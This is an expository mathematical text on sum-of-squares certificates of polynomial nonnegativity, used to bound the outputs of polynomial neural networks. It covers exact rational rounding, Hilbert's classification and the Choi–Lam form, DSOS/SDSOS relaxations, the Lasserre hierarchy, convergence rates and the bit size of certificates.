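The semidefinite program that tightens the flattening bound proves a polynomial nonnegative by writing it as a sum of squares. But some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares, and even a network with four inputs and five hidden products can compute one.

### From coefficients to squares

Suppose p has degree 2d. The search for squares takes five steps:

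1. List the monomials of degree at most d in a vector v. If p is a form, the monomials of degree exactly d are enough.
2. Write p = v'Gv, where G is an unknown symmetric matrix, the Gram matrix.
3. Match coefficients. Each coefficient of p gives one linear equation in the entries of G.
4. Search for a G that satisfies these equations and is positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalue.
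5. Factor G as Σuᵢuᵢ', which gives p = Σ(uᵢ'v)².

Step 4 is a semidefinite program. A suitable G exists exactly when p is a sum of squares, because any squares (uᵢ'v)² that add up to p also give a Gram matrix Σuᵢuᵢ'.

Blekherman and Wesner (2021), in *Lectures on Nonnegative Polynomials and Sums of Squares*, use the example p(x) = 1 + x + 3x² − x³ + x⁴. With v = (1, x, x²), matching coefficients determines everything except one number t, and the rows of G are

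- (1, 1/2, t)
- (1/2, 3 − 2t, −1/2)
- (t, −1/2, 1)

The number t is free because x² arises both as 1·x² and as x·x. G is positive semidefinite when t lies between −1 and (5 − √5)/4, which is about 0.69. Choosing t = 0 gives

p = (1 + x/2)² + (x² − x/2)² + (5/2)x².

At t = −1 the matrix has rank two, so two squares suffice: p = (1 + x/2 − x²)² + (19/4)x².

### Turning decimals into a proof

A solver works in floating-point arithmetic, so its G reproduces the coefficients of p only approximately. The leftover error is a polynomial that may take negative values, so the output is not yet a proof.

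*Sums of squares in Macaulay2* (2018) describes Peyrl and Parrilo's repair, which rounds the entries of G to rational numbers and then projects the result onto the matrices that match the coefficients exactly. The projection is simple because each entry of G contributes to only one coefficient. If a coefficient is too small by r and k entries contribute to it, the projection adds r/k to each of them. *Explicit Separators for Consecutive Levels of Parrilo's Sum-of-Squares Hierarchy* (2026) notes that solving a dense rational system instead had made one of its certificates seem too hard to compute.

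The repaired matrix matches p exactly, but it may have a negative eigenvalue. Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of the solver's matrix and δ the distance from that matrix to the nearest one that matches p exactly. If λ > δ and rounding moves the matrix by less than √(λ² − δ²), the repaired matrix is positive semidefinite. An exact factorisation in rational arithmetic confirms this and gives p as a sum of squares with nonnegative rational weights. *From LLM-Generated Conjectures to Lean Formalizations* (2026) uses this method and passes the result to Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

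The procedure needs λ to be positive. In the example above, t = 0 leaves room for error on both sides, but t = −1 is an endpoint, and if the solver returns −1.0000001 instead, G has a negative eigenvalue. The other endpoint is irrational, so no rational matrix can equal G there. *Explicit Separators* reports that a solver asked only for a feasible G tends to return a low-rank matrix at such an endpoint. Asking it to maximise the smallest eigenvalue of G avoids this.

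That remedy fails if p lies on the boundary of the SOS cone, the set of all sums of squares of a given degree, because then every Gram matrix of p is singular. This happens in two common situations:

- p equals zero at some nonzero point of a form's domain, or at any point if v contains the constant 1. If v₀ is the value of v there, then v₀'Gv₀ = 0, and a positive definite G would not allow this.
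- The verifier asks for the best provable bound. If f − γ had a positive definite Gram matrix, one could raise γ a little and still find squares.

Some boundary polynomials with rational coefficients are sums of squares over the real numbers but not over the rationals, so their numerical certificates can't be turned into exact rational ones. *Sums of squares of polynomials with rational coefficients* (2012) characterises the quartic forms in three variables with this property.

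In practice, a slightly weaker bound is usually enough. For a quartic form f, writing f − γ|x|⁴ as a sum of squares proves that f ≥ γ on the unit sphere. The form |x|⁴ has a diagonal Gram matrix with entries 1 for each xᵢ² and 2 for each xᵢxⱼ, so adding ε|x|⁴ raises every eigenvalue of G by at least ε. A repaired matrix whose smallest eigenvalue is −ε therefore still proves that f ≥ γ − ε.

Henrion, Ibrahim and Magron (2026), in *Exact certification for conic optimization over quadratic modules*, extend this idea to many other problems. One of their examples is the claim that x ≥ −1 on the interval from −1 to 1, with the certificate

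x + 1 = ½(1 + x)² + ½(1 − x²).

The last term is nonnegative on the interval. If rounding changes its weight from ½ to 0.4999, the remainder is 0.5001 + x + 0.4999x². Its Gram matrix has determinant −10⁻⁸, so the remainder is not a sum of squares. Weakening the bound by slightly more than 2 × 10⁻⁸ restores the proof.

Rounding is often the smaller source of error. In another of their examples, the true answer is 0.25, the solver's upper bound is 0.38595, and the exact rational bound is 0.38597. For large matrices, where exact arithmetic is slow, Henrion and colleagues point to methods that avoid writing down a rational matrix by bounding the rounding errors in a floating-point test of positive definiteness.

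### Hilbert's classification

Hermann Minkowski claimed at his doctoral defence that some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares, but he gave no proof. David Hilbert was one of his examiners, and in 1888 he settled the question. Every nonnegative form in n variables of degree 2d is a sum of squares in exactly three cases, as Blekherman and Wesner recount:

- n = 2, with any degree
- 2d = 2, with any number of variables
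- n = 3 and 2d = 4

In every other case, some nonnegative form is not a sum of squares. The SOS test never misses a nonnegative output of a single bilinear layer. For two layers, this guarantee covers up to three inputs without biases, or two with them, because the constant input then counts as one of the n variables.

Hilbert's proof did not produce an explicit exception. Theodore Motzkin found the first one in 1967, apparently without knowing that anyone was looking for it:

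M = x⁴y² + x²y⁴ + z⁶ − 3x²y²z².

The first three terms have the geometric mean x²y²z², and their average is at least this large by the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, so M is nonnegative. We can prove that M is not a sum of squares by using its Newton polytope, the smallest convex set that contains the exponents of all its monomials. If M were a sum of squares, the exponents in each polynomial being squared would lie in half this polytope, so the only possible monomials would be x²y, xy², z³ and xyz. The only product of two of these that gives x²y²z² is xyz·xyz, so the coefficient of x²y²z² would be nonnegative, but in M it is −3.

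### A two-layer network that the test misses

Motzkin's form has degree six. For quartics, the smallest number of variables that allows an exception is four. Goel, Kuhlmann and Reznick (2015), in *On the Choi-Lam analogue of Hilbert's 1888 theorem for Symmetric Forms*, credit Choi and Lam with many examples from the mid-1970s. The Choi–Lam form is

Q = w⁴ + x²y² + y²z² + z²x² − 4wxyz.

A two-layer bilinear network with inputs w, x, y and z can compute w⁴ + x²y² + y²z² + z²x² − 4wxyz. The first layer computes five products: w², xy, yz, zx and wx. The second layer squares the first four and multiplies wx by yz. The readout adds the four squares and subtracts four times wxyz.

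The first four terms of Q are nonnegative, and their product is w⁴x⁴y⁴z⁴. By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means,

w⁴ + x²y² + y²z² + z²x² ≥ 4|wxyz|,

so Q is never negative. It equals zero at (1, 1, 1, 1), for example.

Suppose that Q is a sum of squares of quadratic forms qᵢ. Then the coefficient of x⁴ in Q is the sum of the squared coefficients of x² in the qᵢ. Q has no x⁴ term, so no qᵢ contains x². The same holds for y² and z². Without x², a w²x² term can only come from squaring wx. Q has no such term either, so no qᵢ contains wx, and similarly none contains wy or wz. The only monomials left are w², xy, yz and zx. No product of two of them is wxyz, but Q contains −4wxyz, so Q is not a sum of squares.

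The Horn form is also a nonnegative quartic that the test misses, but it needs five variables.

### What the relaxation returns

The SOS relaxation on the unit sphere finds the smallest c for which Q + c(w² + x² + y² + z²)² is a sum of squares. This proves Q ≥ −c on the sphere, where the true minimum is 0. With s = x² + y² + z², the following identity gives c = 4/117, or about 0.034:

Q + (4/117)(w² + s)² = (11w² − 2s)²/117 + (yz − 2wx/3)² + (zx − 2wy/3)² + (xy − 2wz/3)².

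To check it, expand the last three squares. They add up to

x²y² + y²z² + z²x² − 4wxyz + (4/9)w²s.

The first square contributes (121w⁴ − 44w²s + 4s²)/117. Since 4/9 = 52/117, the combined coefficient of w²s is 8/117. The right side is therefore Q plus (4w⁴ + 8w²s + 4s²)/117, which equals the left side.

No smaller c works. Blekherman and Wesner describe the general tool for proving this, a linear function ℓ that assigns a number to every quartic form and is nonnegative on every square. Here ℓ takes the following values on monomials, and x, y and z are interchangeable:

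| Monomial | Value of ℓ |
|---|---|
| w⁴ | 108 |
| w²x² | 198 |
| x⁴ | 913 |
| x²y² | 88 |
| wxyz | 132 |
| all others | 0 |

Let g be any quadratic form. Write a for its coefficient of w² and b₁, b₂, b₃ for those of x², y², z². Write c₁, c₂, c₃ for the coefficients of yz, zx, xy and d₁, d₂, d₃ for those of wx, wy, wz. Then

ℓ(g²) = 3(6a + 11b₁ + 11b₂ + 11b₃)² + 275[(b₁ − b₂)² + (b₂ − b₃)² + (b₃ − b₁)²] + 22[(2c₁ + 3d₁)² + (2c₂ + 3d₂)² + (2c₃ + 3d₃)²],

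which is never negative, so ℓ is nonnegative on every sum of squares. But ℓ(Q) = 108 + 3·88 − 4·132 = −156, and ℓ((w² + s)²) = 4563. If Q + c(w² + s)² is a sum of squares, then −156 + 4563c ≥ 0, and hence c ≥ 156/4563 = 4/117.

No collection of points has monomial averages that match the values of ℓ up to scale, because the average of Q over those points would be negative. The relaxation cannot rule ℓ out because it requires only that ℓ be nonnegative on squares.

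Even a form that is strictly positive on the unit sphere may not be a sum of squares. For example, Q + 0.03(w² + s)² is at least 0.03 everywhere on the sphere but is not a sum of squares. A verifier that uses this relaxation can prove that the network's output stays above −0.04 on the sphere, but not that it stays above −0.03. The bound c must also be rounded carefully. No certificate exists for c = 0.034188, which is 4/117 rounded to six decimal places, while c = 0.0342 leaves room for rounding.

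Some nonnegative forms that are not sums of squares, including Motzkin's, become sums of squares when multiplied by a power of |x|², but this makes the semidefinite program larger.

### How rare sums of squares become

The exceptions that mathematicians had constructed by hand lay on or near the boundary of the set of nonnegative forms, so one might hope that they are rare. Blekherman (2003), in *There are Significantly More Nonnegative Polynomials than Sums of Squares*, showed that for many variables the opposite is true. He fixed the degree 2k and considered the forms in n variables whose average over the unit sphere is 1. The nonnegative ones fill a bounded convex body, and the sums of squares fill a smaller body inside it. If D is the dimension of both bodies, then

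(volume of nonnegative forms / volume of sums of squares)^(1/D) ≥ c(k)·n^((k−1)/2),

where c(k) depends only on the degree. For quartics, k = 2, and the right side grows like √n.

The D-th root converts a ratio of volumes into a ratio of lengths. The volume ratio alone would be misleading. For quartics in ten variables, D is 714, and shrinking a body by 1% in every direction reduces its volume by a factor of about 1,300. Sums of squares could therefore fill only a tiny fraction of the volume and still give nearly exact bounds. Blekherman's theorem rules this out for large n by showing that the lengths differ by a factor of order √n.

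The proof estimates the size of each body. Let f be a random quartic form with average 0 and mean square 1 on the sphere. Its minimum is typically no lower than about −√n, so one can add about f/√n to |x|⁴ before the sum becomes negative somewhere. For sums of squares, Blekherman bounds the average width of the body by bounding how large the average of f·g² on the sphere can be when g is a quadratic form with mean square 1. This maximum is of order at most 1/n. The ratio of 1/√n to 1/n is √n, the same factor as in the earlier comparison of true and certified maxima for random quartics.

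The theorem gives little information about any particular number of variables. Blekherman's explicit constant c(2) is about 10⁻⁵, so his lower bound exceeds 1 only beyond roughly nine billion variables. Blekherman and Wesner report that the growth rate is exact up to constants, but that doesn't determine where the gap starts to matter. In *DSOS and SDSOS Optimization* (2017), Ahmadi and Majumdar tested random quartics in up to 25 variables. The SOS bound equalled the true minimum on the sphere every time, which they confirmed by finding points where the quartic attains the bound.

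The theorem also treats all coefficients alike. Rojas and Sethuraman (2009), in *Refined Asymptotics for Multigraded Sums of Squares*, take the Newton polytope into account and find that for some polytopes the SOS test may still succeed on most inputs. A trained network's polynomials form another special family, and the test's success rate on them can't be determined from a volume. If the network is small enough, running the test is more informative than a volume estimate.

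### The size of the program

For many networks, the size of the program is a more immediate problem than the gap. A quartic in 784 inputs with terms of every degree up to four needs a vector v with 1 + 784 + 307,720 = 308,505 entries. In double precision, storing G alone takes about 760 gigabytes. Matching coefficients requires about 16 billion equations.

Even much smaller programs take a lot of computation. Ahmadi and Majumdar calculate that a quartic in 50 variables has a Gram matrix with 879,801 distinct entries, a size they considered well beyond reach in 2017. On their machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, a standard solver could not handle more than 25 variables.

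Interior-point methods, the standard choice for accurate solutions, need a lot of memory at each step. First-order methods use fewer resources per step and can handle larger programs, but Machado, Drummond and Jones (2026), in *Lifting-Free Quadratic Sum-Of-Squares Programming*, warn that the solutions these methods produce may be inaccurate. A less accurate solution needs a larger repair after rounding, which weakens the verifier's bound.

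### Diagonally dominant relaxations

Ahmadi and Majumdar avoid semidefinite programming by imposing the stricter condition that G be diagonally dominant, meaning that each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Every such matrix is positive semidefinite, and the condition can be written as linear inequalities, so a linear program can search for G. They call the resulting polynomials DSOS. These are exactly the sums, with nonnegative weights, of squares of the form mᵢ², (mᵢ + mⱼ)² and (mᵢ − mⱼ)², where mᵢ and mⱼ are monomials.

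The SDSOS version allows rescaling the rows and columns of G first, which permits squares (αmᵢ + βmⱼ)² with any coefficients. It requires a second-order cone program, which is harder to solve than a linear program but much easier than a semidefinite one.

Ahmadi and Majumdar compared lower bounds on the minimum of random quartic forms on the unit sphere. The bounds are for one form of each size, and the running times are averages over ten forms.

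| Variables | SOS bound | SDSOS bound | DSOS bound | SOS time | SDSOS time | DSOS time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1.92 | −5.05 | −5.31 | 0.24 s | 0.27 s | 0.30 s |
| 15 | −3.26 | −10.43 | −10.96 | 5.6 s | 0.53 s | 0.38 s |
| 20 | −3.58 | −17.33 | −18.01 | 82 s | 1.1 s | 0.74 s |
| 25 | −3.71 | −25.79 | −26.45 | 1,069 s | 8.7 s | 15.5 s |
| 70 | out of memory | −176.89 | −178.23 | – | 295 s | 343 s |

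The bounds that take less computation are 2.6 to 2.8 times too low at ten variables and about seven times too low at 25. They are useful when the claim has a lot of slack, but a classifier's margin often has little.

They also depend on the choice of coordinates, which is a serious weakness for neural networks. The quadratic (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)² + ½(x₁² + x₂² + x₃²) is a sum of squares, but its matrix has 1.5 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere, so it is not diagonally dominant (1.5 < 1 + 1). Ahmadi and Majumdar prove that the quadratic is not SDSOS and that multiplying it by any power of |x|² does not make it SDSOS. A hidden unit that squares a sum of many pixels produces this kind of expression.

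The list v can also consist of a network's first-layer outputs instead of monomials. If h is the vector of these outputs, the second layer's output is h'Mh for a symmetric matrix M that the verifier can compute from the second layer's weights. With 256 hidden products, M has only 256 rows. If M is positive semidefinite, the output is a sum of squares, and one eigenvalue computation proves it. If the smallest eigenvalue λ is negative, the output is still at least λ|h|². This test misses more cases than the full SOS program because it ignores identities between products of hidden units, but it is fast enough to try first.

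### Using sparsity

If p has few terms, many monomials in v are unnecessary. The Newton polytope rules out some, and the argument that removed x² and then wx from the squares for Q rules out others. *The many faces of degeneracy in conic optimization* (2017) treats such eliminations as steps of facial reduction, which narrows the search to the part of the SOS cone where solutions can lie. The resulting program is smaller and better conditioned. Removing these monomials also helps with rounding, because a monomial that cannot appear forces a row of zeros in G and makes G singular.

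These rules can leave more monomials than necessary. In *Neural Sum-of-Squares*, Pelleriti, Spiegel and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict a short list. For 4x₁⁴ + 12x₁²x₂² + 9x₂⁴ + 1, the full list has six monomials, but 1, x₁² and x₂² are enough because the polynomial equals (2x₁² + 3x₂²)² + 1. A wrong prediction can't produce a false certificate. If the short list yields no sum-of-squares decomposition, the algorithm adds monomials until it succeeds or reaches the full list. Pelleriti and colleagues report speedups of more than 100 times, but they built their training polynomials from short lists, so the gain may be smaller for a network's output.

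Another kind of sparsity, correlative sparsity, concerns which variables occur together. If every term of p involves variables from only one of several small, overlapping groups, the verifier can use a separate Gram matrix for each group. A group of 20 pixels needs a matrix with 231 rows. A network has this structure if each hidden unit reads a few neighbouring pixels and the second layer multiplies only nearby units. *Practical Semialgebraic Optimization via Sparse Sample-Based Sum-of-Squares Programming* (2026) combines correlative sparsity with evaluating polynomials at sample points, and solves a 3D shape alignment problem with 1,600 candidate matches in under 49 seconds on a laptop.

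A dense first layer generally gives every monomial a nonzero coefficient, so neither kind of sparsity helps. Reducing the number of variables may still help. If the output depends on only ten linear combinations of the pixels, the Gram matrix for a quartic with terms of every degree has 66 rows instead of 308,505.

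## Certificates on bounded domains and how large they must be

The polynomial 1 + xy is negative at (2, −1), so it is not a sum of squares. On the box where x and y both lie between −1 and 1 it is never negative, and one identity proves this:

1 + xy = ½(x + y)² + ½(1 − x²) + ½(1 − y²).

The first term is a square, and the other two are nonnegative inside the box. Outside the box they can be negative, so the identity proves nothing there. The domain enters the proof through the polynomials 1 − x² and 1 − y².

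In general, let the domain be the set of points where the polynomials g₁, ..., gₘ are all nonnegative. A certificate that f ≥ 0 on this domain is an identity

f = σ₀ + σ₁g₁ + ... + σₘgₘ,

in which every multiplier σᵢ is a sum of squares. To check it, one expands the right side and confirms that the Gram matrix of each multiplier has no negative eigenvalue.

### What may multiply what

Three theorems give conditions under which such proofs exist, and Laurent and Slot (2024) state all three in *An Overview of Convergence Rates for Sum of Squares Hierarchies*.

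| Theorem | Condition on the domain | Claim | Form of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krivine (1964) and Stengle (1974) | None beyond polynomial inequalities | f ≥ 0 | p₁f = f²ᵏ + p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are sums of products of constraints with SOS multipliers |
| Schmüdgen (1991) | Closed and bounded | f > 0 | f is a sum of products of constraints with SOS multipliers |
| Putinar (1993) | Archimedean | f > 0 | f = σ₀ + Σσᵢgᵢ, with no products of constraints |

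The Krivine–Stengle identity proves f ≥ 0 by contradiction. If f were negative at some point of the domain, the left side would be at most zero there and the right side would be positive. Every true claim of this form has such an identity, but the unknown p₁ multiplies f. When the claim is f − b ≥ 0, p₁ also multiplies b, so to find the best bound b, a verifier must fix b, search for a proof, and repeat with another b.

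Schmüdgen's and Putinar's theorems do not multiply f by an unknown polynomial, so one semidefinite program can optimise b directly. Schmüdgen's version allows products of constraints, as in the term σ(1 − x²)(1 − y²). With one constraint per pixel, 784 pixels give 2⁷⁸⁴ possible products, or about 10²³⁶. Putinar's version uses each constraint separately and needs only 785 multipliers.

The Archimedean condition requires that R − |x|² have a certificate of Putinar's form for some number R. The box meets this condition because its constraints 1 − xᵢ² add up to n − |x|². Other bounded domains meet it once we add the inequality of a ball that contains them. On a sphere the constraint is an equation, |x|² = 1, so any polynomial may multiply 1 − |x|², which is zero everywhere on the sphere. Schmüdgen's and Putinar's certificates are then the same.

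### The Lasserre hierarchy

Neither theorem gives the degree that the multipliers need, so the Lasserre hierarchy searches at increasing degrees. At level r, it finds the largest lower bound b for which f − b has a Putinar certificate whose terms all have degree at most 2r. If f is a quartic, r must therefore be at least 2. The bounds never get worse as r grows, and by Putinar's theorem they converge to the true minimum.

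The largest matrix in the semidefinite program, the Gram matrix of σ₀, has "n + r choose r" rows.

| Inputs | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21 | 231 | 1,771 |
| 784 | 785 | 308,505 | 80,931,145 |

In double precision, the last matrix would take up about 52 petabytes.

The second level can be much stronger than the first. For the maximum cut of the five-cycle, the first level gives a bound of 4.52, and the second gives the true value, 4. The proof uses the polynomial

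T(a, b, c) = 1 + ab + bc + ca.

If a, b and c are signs, T is 4 when all three agree and 0 otherwise, so T = T²/4 at every corner of the box. The square has degree four, which level two allows and level one doesn't. Now cut the pentagon into three triangles that share vertex 1:

T(x₁, x₂, x₃) + T(−x₁, x₃, x₄) + T(x₁, x₄, x₅) = 3 + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ + x₄x₅ + x₅x₁.

The terms for the two diagonals cancel. At a corner, the right side equals 2(4 − f), where f is the size of the cut. So 4 − f is one eighth of the sum of three squares, and no cut exceeds 4.

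The bound also has a level-two certificate on the whole box. As polynomials,

4 − f = ½(T₁ + T₂ + T₃) + ½Σ(1 − xᵢ²),

where T₁, T₂ and T₃ are the three triangle terms. With u = 1 − a², v = 1 − b² and w = 1 − c², two identities finish the proof:

4T = T² + u(b + c)² + v(c + a)² + w(a + b)² + uv + vw + wu,
uv = ½(u + v)² + ½a²u + ½b²v − ½u − ½v.

The only negative terms are multiples of the constraints 1 − xᵢ². They add up to at most 3/8 of any one constraint, and the ½ already present in 4 − f is enough to offset them.

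### Where convergence rates come from

Most proofs of a convergence rate average the polynomial over the domain. An averaging operator K replaces a function h by

(Kh)(x) = ∫ K(x, y)h(y) dμ(y),

where μ is a probability distribution on the domain. Choose the kernel K(x, y) so that for each fixed y it has a certificate of limited degree as a polynomial in x. If h is nonnegative, Kh is a nonnegative combination of such polynomials and also has a certificate.

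To certify f + ε for a nonnegative f, let h = K⁻¹(f + ε), the function that K averages to f + ε. If K⁻¹ changes f + ε by at most ε, then h is still nonnegative, so f + ε = Kh has a certificate. How fast ε can shrink as the degree grows depends on how close a kernel of a given degree can be to the identity.

Laurent and Slot (2021), in *An effective version of Schmüdgen's Positivstellensatz for the hypercube*, illustrate this with f(x) = 1 − x² − x³ + x⁴ on the interval from −1 to 1 and ε = 0.1. Undoing their kernel of degree seven leaves a nonnegative function, which gives a certificate of degree eight. With the kernel of degree five, the resulting function is negative somewhere, so the argument fails.

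### How fast the bounds converge

*The sum-of-squares hierarchy on the sphere, and applications in quantum information theory* (Fang and Fawzi, 2019) bounds the hierarchy's error at level ℓ for a form in n variables on the unit sphere. The error is at most (Cn/ℓ)² times the difference between the form's maximum and minimum, where C depends only on the form's degree. The bound holds only for ℓ ≥ Cn, so the level must grow at least in proportion to n for the bound to apply.

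For the box, Laurent and Slot proved that Schmüdgen's certificates have an error of order 1/r² when the dimension n and the degree d of f are fixed. The certificates have degree (r + 1)n, and r must be at least πd√(2n). For a quartic in 784 variables, r must therefore be at least 498, so the theorem applies only to certificates of degree 391,216 or more. Even with 20 variables, the minimum degree is 1,620, and the largest matrix has about 10⁴⁰ rows.

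Putinar's certificates on the box took longer to analyse. Before 2023, the best degree bound grew like the tenth power of f_max/f_min, the ratio of the polynomial's maximum to its minimum. Baldi and Slot (2023), in *Degree bounds for Putinar's Positivstellensatz on the hypercube*, reduced the exponent from ten to one, which corresponds to an error of order 1/r. Gribling, de Klerk and Vera (2026), in *Squared polynomial approximation kernels for the hypercube*, improved the error to order (log r)³/r² by squaring a kernel.

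*Optimal degree bounds for sum-of-squares representations* (Taveira Blomenhofer, Gribling and colleagues, October 2026) announced rates that would largely settle the question. The table gives the order of the worst error at level k for a fixed polynomial and a fixed domain.

| Domain | Certificate | Earlier bound on the error | Bound announced in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | Either kind | 1/k² | 1/k⁴ |
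| Box | Schmüdgen | 1/k² | 1/k⁴ |
| Box | Putinar | (log k)³/k² | 1/k⁴ |
| Any closed and bounded domain | Schmüdgen | A power of 1/k that depends on the domain | (log k)²/k² |
| Any Archimedean domain | Putinar | A power of 1/k that depends on the domain | (log k)⁴/k² |

Taveira Blomenhofer and colleagues also give examples that converge no faster than the rate in the last column, except for the sphere, where they give only an upper bound on the error. They produced the results with extensive use of generative AI and have so far published machine-checked proofs in Lean but no written ones. A reader can therefore trust the theorems as formalised but has no written explanation yet of why they hold. *Sharp Degree Bounds for Putinar Certificates in Terms of the Positivity Margin* (Zhao and Gan, 2026) gives a written proof of the rate in the last row and a matching example.

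The rate 1/k⁴ holds more generally when, at every point of the domain, the constraints that equal zero have linearly independent gradients. The usual descriptions of the box, ball and sphere satisfy this condition, but other descriptions of the same domains can violate it. For example, the inequality (1 − x²)³ ≥ 0 describes the interval from −1 to 1, but the gradient of (1 − x²)³ vanishes at both ends. Stengle showed in 1996 that certifying that 1 − x² + ε is nonnegative under this constraint requires a degree of order at least 1/√ε. Henrion later computed the exact error at level k as 1/(k(k − 2)), so at level ten one can prove only that 1 − x² ≥ −0.0125. If the interval is described by 1 − x² ≥ 0 instead, there is no error, because the inequality to be certified is the constraint itself.

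### Why convergence does not contradict NP-hardness

All these rates assume a fixed number of variables, n. The size of the semidefinite program is polynomial in n when the level is fixed, and polynomial in the level when n is fixed. NP-hardness concerns families of problems in which n grows, and in those families the level needed for an exact answer may grow with n.

On the corners of the box, every function equals a polynomial of degree at most n, because xᵢ² = 1 removes all higher powers. If μ is the minimum of f on the corners, the square root of f − μ is therefore such a polynomial, and its square certifies that f ≥ μ there. This makes the hierarchy exact by level n at the latest, but the matrix at level n has 2ⁿ rows, about a million for 20 variables and 10²³⁶ for 784. Unless P equals NP, no fixed level gives the maximum cut of every graph.

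The constants also grow with n. *Degree Bounds for Positivstellensätze of general semialgebraic sets* (Heijmans-Kuryatnikova, Vera and Zuluaga, 2026) quotes an explicit constant for Schmüdgen's certificates on the box, 2π(√2(n + 1))^((d+1)/2), which multiplies the square root of f_max/f_min. For a quartic in 784 variables, this constant is about 2.6 × 10⁸.

These are worst-case guarantees, and the hierarchy often does far better, as it did for the five-cycle and for Ahmadi and Majumdar's random quartics. In practice, a verifier runs the highest level that fits in memory and checks whether the resulting bound proves the claim. The convergence theorems are of little help in predicting whether it will.

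### Claims that hold with no slack

Schmüdgen's and Putinar's theorems require f to be strictly positive. If f touches zero on the domain, there may be no certificate at any level.

The polynomial (1 − x²)(1 − y²) is nonnegative on the box, and a two-layer network with a constant input can compute it. It is its own Schmüdgen certificate. Suppose it also had a Putinar certificate,

(1 − x²)(1 − y²) = σ₀ + σ₁(1 − x²) + σ₂(1 − y²).

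Let x = 1 − a and y = 1 − b, so the corner (1, 1) is at a = b = 0. Near the corner, the left side is 4ab plus higher-degree terms.

1. At the corner, the left side and both constraints are zero, so σ₀ is zero too. A sum of squares that vanishes at a point has no linear terms there.
2. The linear terms on the right are therefore 2a·σ₁ + 2b·σ₂, with σ₁ and σ₂ evaluated at the corner. The left side has no linear terms, so σ₁ and σ₂ also vanish at the corner.
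3. The products σ₁(1 − x²) and σ₂(1 − y²) then start at degree three, and σ₀ alone must supply the term 4ab. But the quadratic part of σ₀ is a sum of squares, and 4ab is negative when a and b have opposite signs.

Adding ε > 0 makes a certificate possible. Baldi and Slot proved that its degree is at least of order ε^(−1/8), the first such lower bound for a standard description of the box. Taveira Blomenhofer and colleagues raised the bound to ε^(−1/4), which matches their upper bound.

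Products of constraints don't always help. The Choi–Lam form Q is nonnegative everywhere but has no Schmüdgen certificate on the box. Every product of constraints equals 1 at the origin, so the lowest-degree terms of the multipliers there are sums of squares and can't cancel one another. Since Q has only terms of degree four, a certificate would make Q a sum of squares, which it isn't. Certifying Q + ε on the box also requires a degree of order at least ε^(−1/4).

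Polynomials in one or two variables are exceptions. Every polynomial that is nonnegative on an interval has a certificate of degree at most one above its own, and every polynomial that is nonnegative on the square has a Schmüdgen certificate.

### Certificates with enormous numbers

A certificate of low degree may still be too long to write down, because the numbers in it may need exponentially many bits. O'Donnell (2017) pointed out in *SOS Is Not Obviously Automatizable, Even Approximately* that this makes it unclear whether a degree-d SOS program in n variables can be solved in time n^(O(d)), although researchers had often said it could.

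Repeated squaring can cause this. Take variables y₁, ..., yₘ with the equations

y₁² = y₂, y₂² = y₃, ..., yₘ₋₁² = yₘ, yₘ² = 0.

The only solution has every yᵢ equal to zero, so the claim y₁ ≥ −1/4 is true with room to spare. It also has a proof of degree two, which begins

y₁ + 1/4 = 2(y₁ + 1/4)² + 2(1/16 − y₁²).

Replacing y₁² with y₂ leaves the claim y₂ ≤ 1/16, which the next step proves in the same way, and so on to the last equation.

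Every degree-two proof of the claim contains a huge number. The point with y₁ = −1/2, y₂ = 1/4, y₃ = 1/16 and so on satisfies all the equations except the last, where yₘ² is 2^(−2ᵐ) instead of zero. The claim is false at this point, since y₁ + 1/4 = −1/4. The squares in the proof are nonnegative there, so the term with yₘ² must contribute −1/4 or less, and its multiplier must have absolute value at least 2^(2ᵐ)/4. With m = 20, that number has more than a million binary digits. Adding the bounds yᵢ² ≤ 1 doesn't help, because the point satisfies them.

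Raghavendra and Weitz (2017), in *On the Bit Complexity of Sum-of-Squares Proofs*, give a condition that keeps the numbers in a proof small. It covers the usual SOS formulations of clique and constraint-satisfaction problems, and the constraint that x has length 1. They also construct a system of equations on zero-one variables and a nonnegative polynomial that has a degree-two proof, but whose proofs with small numbers all have degree at least of order √n. Raising the degree does not always avoid this problem. Hakoniemi (2021), in *Monomial-size vs. Bit-complexity in Sums-of-Squares and Polynomial Calculus*, found systems for which any SOS refutation (a proof that the constraints have no solution) needs either exponentially many monomials or a coefficient of doubly exponential size.

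A box with no further equations does not require very large coefficients when the degree is fixed. On the smaller box where every |xᵢ| ≤ 1/2, each constraint 1 − xᵢ² is at least 3/4, so each multiplier σᵢ is at most 4/3 of the maximum of f there, which limits its coefficients. Very large coefficients may be needed when a verifier adds variables for the hidden units and equations to define them, because a stack of squaring layers produces such a chain. A network doesn't impose the final equation yₘ² = 0, but a claim about inputs at which some unit is zero would add it.

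### Certificates from linear programming

Handelman's certificates use nonnegative numbers as multipliers instead of sums of squares. On the box, the terms are products of the factors 1 − xᵢ and 1 + xᵢ. For the opening example,

1 + xy = ½(1 + x)(1 + y) + ½(1 − x)(1 − y).

A linear program can find the weights, but the number of products grows quickly with the number of inputs. There are 135,751 products of degree at most four for 20 inputs, and about 2.5 × 10¹¹ for 784.

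A nonzero polynomial that is zero at an interior point of the box has no Handelman certificate, because every product of the factors is strictly positive there. For example, x² has none on an interval with 0 in its interior. Certificates that use squares avoid this limitation because a square can be zero at an interior point.

The Bernstein basis shows how slowly the bounds improve as the degree grows. For one variable x in [−1, 1], let t = (1 + x)/2 and write f as a combination of the polynomials "N choose k" · tᵏ(1 − t)ᴺ⁻ᵏ for k = 0, ..., N. These are nonnegative on the interval and add up to 1, so the smallest coefficient is a lower bound on f, found without optimisation. For x² and even N, the smallest coefficient is −1/(N − 1), so degree 100 proves only that x² ≥ −1/99. No Handelman certificate of the same degree in one variable gives a better bound.

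Laurent and Slot credit de Klerk and Laurent with showing that, for general polynomials on the box, Handelman certificates reach error ε at a degree of order 1/ε. Laurent and Slot's own theorem gives a degree of order 1/√ε for Schmüdgen's certificates. The Bernstein form in n variables has (N + 1)ⁿ coefficients, or about 3.5 billion for a single bilinear layer with 20 inputs and N = 2, so it is best suited to networks with few inputs.

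### Bounding a network's sensitivity

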